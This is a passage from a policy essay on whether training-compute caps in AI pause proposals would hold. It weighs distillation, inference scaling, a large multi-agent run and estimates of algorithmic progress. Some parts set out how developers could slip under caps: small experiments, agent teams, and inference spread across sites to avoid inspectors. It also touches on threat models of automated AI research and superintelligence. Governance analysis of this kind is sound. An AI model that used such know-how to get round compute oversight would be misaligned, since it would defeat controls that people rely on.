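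This gap matters less to MIRI than it would to others, because MIRI is trying to prevent superintelligence. In the R1 experiment, the students came close to their teacher but did not overtake it, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If a cap kept anyone from training stronger teachers, distillation would mostly spread abilities that existing models already have. Students could still improve with further training, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to help its own students substantially, but the post-training limit would restrict those gains.

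People who worry mainly about misuse have less reason to be reassured. If a large model can already help someone make a biological weapon, small copies without its safeguards would make that help available to many more people, and training each copy could take far less compute than any of the proposed caps.

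## Computing power used after training

Distillation and fine-tuning add to the count of training operations, even if only slightly, but inference does not. People can still get better results from a finished model by using more computing power each time they run it. A cap on training is therefore a poor guide to how much existing models could do during a pause.

### More computing power for the same model

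The simplest way to use more inference is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Users can also ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer, or run many copies as a team of agents that divide the work and message each other. Researchers call these methods inference scaling.

Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. Once a model has generated about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, its use has therefore taken as much computation as its training. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens, not counting the input text it processes.

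Simple probability explains why repeated attempts help. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, so repeated attempts work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result.

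Computing power used after training can improve a system's performance very substantially. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives the ratings of AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. The trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without searching ahead, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, who are in the low 3,000s. With that gap, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 on average against the same network with search.

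OpenAI brought inference scaling to widely used language models with o1, which it announced in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning during training and with more compute used on each question after training.

Epoch AI compared o1 at its high setting with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. GPT-4o scored 48% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The gain came partly from that training and partly from longer answers, but the two effects are hard to separate because the training taught the model to make good use of the extra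 tokens.

### How much training inference can replace

Ord proposed a rule of thumb in an earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It converts extra inference into the training compute that would have had the same effect:

effective training compute ≈ training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

By this rule, ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as five times as much training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A model at MIRI's cap could then match one at Aguirre's.

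Ord cites earlier work which found that ten times as much inference was worth between 3 and 10 times as much pre-training, so the exponent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The table shows how the exponent changes the effective training compute, in FLOP, of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Increase in inference | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
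| 100 times | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10,000 times | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares public test results for models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper is a MIRI fellowship project and gives the author's own views.

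Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which would fit Ord's exponent of 0.7 almost exactly. But the two token counts differ only by a factor of 14, which implies an exponent of about 0.86 and makes inference a better substitute for training. The smaller models' tokens also take less compute to produce, so a model with a third of the parameters needs only about five times as much compute to write 14 times as many tokens.

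Other results in the same study give more support to a cap. In every half-year period since reasoning models appeared, scores stopped rising once models had used a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. So what the bottom row of the table describes may not be possible with a model of that size. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what inference can achieve, and that compute thresholds remain useful.

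How far inference compute can substitute for training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day in 2025. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra inference helps small models mainly with tasks they can already nearly do.

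On most of the tests, though, newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off. Ord points out that OpenAI ran o3, the successor to o1, with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and still saw improvement. Part of that improvement came from training, since o3 and o1-mini are different models.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that Ruiloba Portilla measured only single runs, not the effect of making many attempts and filtering the results. The study also did not cover teams of agents, and the largest known use of inference on one problem involved a very large team.

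### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which solves one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The paper proves that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the predicted motion breaks down, within a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents found the proof, running on a model that the public cannot use.

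OpenAI's figures, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, allow a rough estimate of the scale. The agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 410,000 tokens a second for the whole team. If the model used 10^12 parameters for each token, which would make it very large, writing that much text, at 2 operations per parameter, took:

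2 × 10^12 × (1.3 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a quarter of what MIRI's cap would allow for a single training run. The true total is higher, because the agents also had to read each other's messages and their own earlier work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". A single proof may therefore have cost about as much as training DeepSeek-V3 did two years earlier.

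Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this success was due to the amount of inference. OpenAI said the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that a sudden improvement in its performance was part of the reason it attempted the run. A weaker model might have failed even with 10,000 agents. But a training cap adopted the day after OpenAI finished the stronger model would not have prevented the run.

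### The objection to a training cap

Ord wrote in February 2025 that inference scaling threatened to break "this entire approach of training-compute thresholds", because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it if its users paid for the inference. In the October version of the essay, he says instead that inference scaling complicates the approach but does not mean governments should give it up. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference, he argues, so the most capable models will probably still be ones trained with a lot of compute.

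The softer version suits thresholds that only select models for testing, as Heim and Koessler propose, because testers can give a model a large inference budget to see what a determined user might get it to do. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account. Under a ban, whoever sets the cap has to guess in advance how much people will later get out of a model by running it with more computing power.

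Pause proposals could allow for increased inference by setting the training cap lower. A government that considered 10^24 FLOP the highest safe level would have to set the cap at about 4 × 10^22 to leave room for a hundredfold increase in inference under Ord's rule. MIRI might not need to lower its cap that much, because it based the cap on recent models, many of which already reason at length.

Ord considered adding inference to the total, but saw a serious problem with making a model's legality depend on how somebody was using it at the time. A training threshold instead identifies dangerous models. He suggests a second, lower threshold, at perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models trained to use long reasoning. This would cover most leading models by late 2026 and lose some of the simplicity that makes a compute limit attractive.

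Small models run with extra computing power are probably a lesser problem for a pause than existing large models. MIRI's treaty would leave in use models trained with far more compute, and anyone who wanted the best results would run those. Some critics of PauseAI argue on internet forums that its demand assumes progress comes from bigger training runs. PauseAI's compute limit and its condition on expected test scores apply only to training new models, so neither would prevent a company from running an old model on ten times as many chips.

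Better software around the model could also improve its abilities. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude models access to files, programming tools and databases. Claude Code makes them much better at programming without additional training.

The cost of running AI models might fall more slowly under a pause than it does now. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one general index falls 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give results from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. These figures are based on the cheapest model that reaches each score, and new models account for much of the decline. A cap, especially one combined with a ban on research, would prevent many such models from being developed. Chips would still get cheaper, but Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year.

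Developers can also use inference to produce data for the next round of training. A model uses extra inference to find better answers than it would normally give, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the cycle repeats. Ord calls this process iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, but Ord was unsure whether language models could and noted that laboratories had not yet shown it. Because each cycle changes a model's parameters, a cap can restrict this use of inference, although it can't restrict deployment. The strength of that restriction depends on whether the rules count the compute that produced the data.

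### Does heavy inference need too many chips to hide?

Lennart Heim, who defended compute thresholds with Koessler, discussed inference scaling in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025. He considers it a new way to make progress alongside the old one. If a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, it occupies its chips ten times as long, so a country needs more chips to serve the same number of users. Heim therefore thinks controls on chips remain important and may even matter more. He also expects the line between training and deployment to become increasingly blurred, which is a problem for a rule that restricts only training.

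The need for chips also limits who can use a model at full strength. A forum post from January 2025, *Scaling inference*, argues that terrorists who stole a leading model would struggle to pay for enough inference to make much use of it. Ord argues that the need for inference also slows deployment. If a new model's ability depends on using 100 times as much inference, its developer can use it for only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give governments time to study them.

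This argument is good for widespread use but weaker for people who need only a few answers. Ord points out that they could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on the one question that matters to them. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, that answer would cost $1,000, which a terrorist group could easily afford. The plateaus offer some protection, since most of the extra compute may be wasted.

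The argument also barely covers the companies that already have the chips, which are the main target of a pause. They could easily afford a project costing a few million dollars. Inspectors could see that a large data centre was busy, but they would also need to know what it was doing, because 10,000 agents working on one problem and a service answering millions of customers may use the same chips and the same model. Ord adds that developers can spread inference over several sites much more easily than training, so watching only the largest data centres would miss some of it.

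### Aguirre's speed limit

Of the advocates' replies, Aguirre's is the most direct. Keep the Future Human combines its training cap with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system produces its outputs. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives the number of chips:

10^20 / (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

A single system could therefore use the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, is about 15 times as fast. It could legally run 15 separate systems at full speed, but not one system on all its chips. Aguirre suggests that the chips could enforce the limit, for example by connecting only to other chips on an approved list.

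The rule needs a definition of a system. The Keep the Future Human appendix defines one using the same compute causal graph it uses for training. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents would count as one system, since a message from any of them might have influenced the proof. A model's answers to unrelated questions from two customers would not count as the work of one system. Many business uses fall in between. For instance, if a company's agents all edit the same software, a change by one may affect the work of every other.

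The proposal is also ambiguous about what its cap of 10^27 FLOP covers. The main text applies it to all the compute that goes into an output, which would include inference. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train would then have 10^26 left for any single output, or about 12 days of work at the maximum speed. The appendix lists 10^27 FLOP as a limit on training and, for inference, mentions only the speed limit. Under that version, a system could work on one problem for years.

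Either version would probably have allowed OpenAI's run. Again assuming 10^12 active parameters, writing 410,000 tokens a second takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the limit. At that rate per agent, a system at the limit could contain 1.2 million agents. The reported cost of several million dollars suggests the run was closer to the limit, within a factor of ten, because renting 100,000 H100s for 88 hours at $2 an hour each costs about $18 million, and perhaps less than half that at late 2026 prices. The run might have exceeded the limit in *A Narrow Path*, which is ten times lower.

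Aguirre's limit on inference, like his training cap, is only a backstop against superintelligence, and it would do little to restrict inference at the scale laboratories use today.

### MIRI's condition for leaving inference free

MIRI's treaty would let people run existing models as much as they like. Scher and colleagues say this works only if the halt comes before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that could do a substantial part of AI development by itself. After that, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would mean more invasive inspections.

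When MIRI published the treaty in November 2025, it thought existing models had not reached either point, but it saw inference scaling as an early sign that AI might come to depend less on large training runs. MIRI thought the treaty would probably be enough if governments acted soon, but that the situation "could deteriorate" if they waited, as they have now done for a year.

The Navier–Stokes result does not show that a model could cause a catastrophe. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and solving a mathematics problem is very far from that. The run is more relevant to MIRI's concern about automated AI development. In almost four days, a team of agents solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for about 90 years, and a similar team might well find better training methods. AI research is harder to automate in one respect,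 because testing ideas about training usually requires experiments on chips, which the treaty would restrict, while a computer can check a proof without training anything.

Even so, MIRI's condition looks much less secure than it did in 2025. The treaty would exempt the strongest models that existed when it took effect, including any that a laboratory had trained but not released. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Better ways to organize a team of agents might therefore remain legal, although Scher and colleagues caution that a new way of using inference could endanger the treaty with little warning.

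A government that thought runs like OpenAI's were too dangerous to allow would need a much lower speed limit than Aguirre's. Based on the token-count estimate, the limit would have to be below 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, for any one system. Thousands of companies could afford that many chips for a few days, so enforcing the limit would require the kind of inspections MIRI hoped to avoid by stopping earlier.

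## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A fixed cap permits better models every year, because developers keep learning to get the same results with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If a new method lets a developer match an old model with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold.

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold reductions a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would come under MIRI's cap of 10^24 in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in less than seven months at the fastest.

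### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Researchers can measure it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and compute estimates.

Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating hypothetical results, such as how capable a model a developer could have built with the methods of 2012 and the computers of 2025. Researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

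Catching up to an existing model is often easier than moving ahead, because other developers know that its abilities are achievable and can train on its answers, a method called distillation. As Epoch AI points out, distillation does not raise the highest level of ability. A fast catch-up rate is therefore only weak evidence about how soon someone could train a superintelligence below a cap.

### The historical baseline

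The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Over a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of

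2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

which people usually round to three. The interval corresponds to between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year. Epoch AI now gives a much wider one, from 1.5 to 64, based on updated data.

The transformer accounts for a large part of the total. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to it had the same effect as using about 7.2 times as much compute, or as two years of progress at the average rate.

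The study measured how well models predict text and left out post-training, so it doesn't cover most of what has changed since. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests.

### Scher's estimate

A month after MIRI's draft treaty appeared, its lead author, Aaron Scher, looked at newer models, dating from 2023 to 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

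Scher picked a score, such as 40, and went through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had. Scher then drew a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to get the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. Scher repeated this for every multiple of five, but only one model qualified at 65, which was too few for a line.

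| Score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in Scher's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

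The median of these rates is 16. Scher also took a geometric mean of the rates, giving more weight to the levels that seemed more reliable, and got 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

The higher figure depends heavily on one row, the one for a score of 45. That row covers less than seven months, in which the compute needed fell roughly 300-fold, and the same pace over a full year would be a 30,000-fold fall. Without that row, the weighted mean would be about 25. The median would barely change, so it summarizes the table better.

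As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and did better on most tests. Training compute thus fell elevenfold, equivalent to about 46-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, so extra inference compute offset some of the reduction in training compute.

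Scher expected the compute needed for a capability to fall twentyfold over the following year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold. Before the analysis, Scher had believed the rate was threefold, and MIRI had used that figure to choose its cap.

These rates apply to the compute of a model's own training run, mostly its pre-training. Scher kept distilled models in the data, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. The rates therefore suit a cap like MIRI's, which does not count the teacher model's compute. If a cap counted that compute recursively, the totals would fall more slowly.

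### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the analysis in the comments below it. Shah thought the results were due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute without much real progress. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Llama and Grok and another for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

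When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but added that the mean had changed a lot for the removal of just two models, probably because of Grok 3 alone.

Shah also objected that the method gives absurdly different answers depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the rates ranged from 1.15-fold to about 19,400-fold. With all the estimates, including one for Grok 4, the highest was above 10^16-fold. Scher replied that the exact number was not important, since even the lower results were mostly above threefold.

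Shah also gave reasons to think the method overstates progress. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, test questions may leak into training data, and newer models use more inference. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

The two then compared forecasts, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 in Scher's data. Each predicted the training compute of the cheapest model that would score 65 a year later:

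| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold |

Scher was surprised at how close they were. Shah still expected true catch-up progress to be slower than the forecast implied, because of the problems with the scores.

### What became of the forecast

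By the deadline, a score of 65 no longer meant the same thing because the tests had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped three of the ten tests and added harder ones. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. By late September 2026, only three of the original tests remained, one of them revised, and version 5.0 removed all three in October.

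Read literally, the forecast was about a model near or beyond the best in the world, which nobody had in mind in 2025. The leader on 6 August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

A more sensible comparison is how much compute it took to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same scale. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page later listed that model at 32.9, and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* page listed it at 25.4, both from Artificial Analysis data. These scores probably come from versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the scale, respectively. The two pages give identical results on individual tests such as GPQA Diamond, so the lower score does not mean the model had become worse.

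The starting point may also be wrong. The LLMBase results for the ten tests in the 2025 index average 57, not 65.9. Scher's figure of 65.9 may be for a different version of the model, in which case the bar should be somewhat higher than these later scores suggest.

Two small models from 2026 come close to testing the forecast:

- **North Mini Code**, a programming model from Cohere, uses 3 billion parameters for each token. It scored 27.6 in June, just before version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis. If Cohere trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5, it took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly Shah's figure. But it fell short of the 32.9 that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp probably scored on that scale.
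- **Qwen 3.8 27B** scored 52 in August, level with or just behind models many times its size, as Willison noted. That is about twice the DeepSeek model's later score. On the same assumption about tokens, and if it uses all its parameters for each one, it took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times Shah's figure and slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

The evidence therefore doesn't clearly confirm or refute the forecast. The second model shows a large gain in capability at roughly the same compute, but a developer who only wanted to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp could have used a smaller model. A thirteenfold fall in the compute needed looks plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out a threefold or twentyfold fall.

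The episode also shows a risk of adjusting a cap by tracking test scores. The best-known index changed so much within a year that two careful forecasters could not use it to settle a simple question.

### What the estimates measure

In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training, including post-training. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Researchers know the training compute of only a few models, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long.

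| Source | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly pre-training | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025, mostly pre-training | 16-fold | – |
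| Scher, overall expectation | The following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) treats direct comparison, which is essentially Scher's method, as the less reliable of its two approaches and puts it in an appendix. Scher objected that the paper's main method relies on just 12 Llama models to establish how scores rise with compute. Both criticisms are fair and are a good reason to quote a range.

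The newsletter also gives a reason to doubt that better algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible.

Better data could explain much of the difference. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily, pay experts to write examples and use other models to generate more. The newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its "teacher", the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A cap would limit improvements in data only by keeping developers from training stronger teachers.

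The newsletter's other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. In one study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, most of the gain since the LSTM would come from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more text. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation.

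If the explanation is right, part of the measured progress came from making training runs bigger, which a cap would stop. A developer who stayed at 10^24 FLOP would get whatever compute saving the transformer offers at that size, but the saving would not keep growing.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), estimating that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. Byrnes admits having no experience of training language models.

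Byrnes thinks the 2024 estimate is mostly a product of its method. In a hypothetical case, developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and afterwards change only the size of their training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as runs got bigger, the method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved the algorithms after 2018.

Byrnes also suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly fourfold efficiency gain a year includes double-counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed, fall to 40% when it connects more of them, and return to 60% after engineers fix the problem. The company might count the recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outsider would see only more chips running as well as before. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can exceed its top speed.

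Byrnes tests these ideas on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests dividing the saving like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (running the chips better) × 8 (data) = 600

A cap counts operations, so only the factors of 5 and 8 are relevant. Together they reduce the operations needed fortyfold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, but it shows how cost can fall much more than FLOP.

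This critique weakens the 2024 estimate more than Scher's. All the leading models in Scher's data already used transformers, so the switch from the LSTM cannot explain their progress. Better data, distillation and tuning to tests can explain it, and Byrnes agrees that data has had important effects. These gains matter to a cap if they let a developer reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations, whether or not they are called algorithmic.

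*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for the same capability also differs between developers, by a factor of up to 61. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to what the most efficient company could do under a cap, and a cautious regulator would have to plan for that company. The paper also finds that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient over the period it studied, while the compute used for leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. It concludes that compute has driven most progress at the frontier, and that better technique matters most for smaller models.

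### Faster progress at Anthropic

All these estimates describe a period when people did most AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

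METR measured how quickly scores were rising on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It did not measure compute efficiency. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

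The finding still bears on efficiency because, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

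Converting this result into a yearly fall in compute requires strong assumptions. Suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined fifteenfold increase. If scores rise with the logarithm of that product, doubling their pace would take a 225-fold increase each year. With training compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, it would have to grow 500-fold. These numbers are too sensitive to the starting assumption to be estimates, but they show that a modest-sounding change in the pace of scores could have a very large effect on a cap.

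There are other explanations for the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain later. If so, that gain would explain the faster pace without AI systems helping with research, and there is less reason to expect another doubling.

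Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overestimated AI's contribution to the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli sees this as a reason for governments to restrict the compute used for research.

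### Would a cap slow the gains?

Finding better methods takes compute too, so a cap might slow the progress that undermines it. To test this idea on past discoveries, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop each one (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

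Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute to develop. Training all the models in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/25,000 of MIRI's cap and 1/250 of its oversight threshold. Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. But some of these nine needed many chips for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a way to spread training across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

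Barnett asked which algorithmic innovations would have been possible under much stricter limits than any pause proposal contains. About half would have been possible with total operations capped at the training compute of GPT-2, and about half with a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and everything companies keep secret. Excluding innovations that need almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But that would be the total for all of a paper's experiments, and the caps in pause proposals apply to single runs, so researchers could still stay under the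 cap by keeping each experiment small.

Some people think that most discoveries depend on plentiful compute, and that a list of successes cannot show this dependence. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 forum post, finds it absurd to think that if computers had stopped improving in 2011, researchers would have made the same discoveries at half the speed. The commenter argues that researchers need cheap trial and error to find what works, and that other people tend to ignore ideas that nobody has shown to work at a convincing scale. The reply in the thread is that this requires many small runs, which the usual proposals to restrict chips would not block.

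Companies' experience suggests that large experiments are needed. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training a model like GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that companies with little compute find it harder to run experiments, and that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

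This argument is much weaker under a cap, because a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP only needs methods that work at that size and can test them there. Even Chinchilla, which required an expensive series of large runs, would have fitted under that cap. The model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap would mainly prevent the discovery of methods that help only in larger runs, which developers who obeyed it could not use anyway.

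Limiting the total compute for research would probably do more. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress by a factor of 2.8. Developers could make up for the cut with 6.6 times as much labour. That would be hard with people but easier if AI agents can do the work, and a pause on training would not stop developers from running those agents.

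Barnett thinks governments would have to combine caps with other measures, such as legal limits on research. Strict caps could also steer researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and suit small models.

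## Lowering and raising the cap over time

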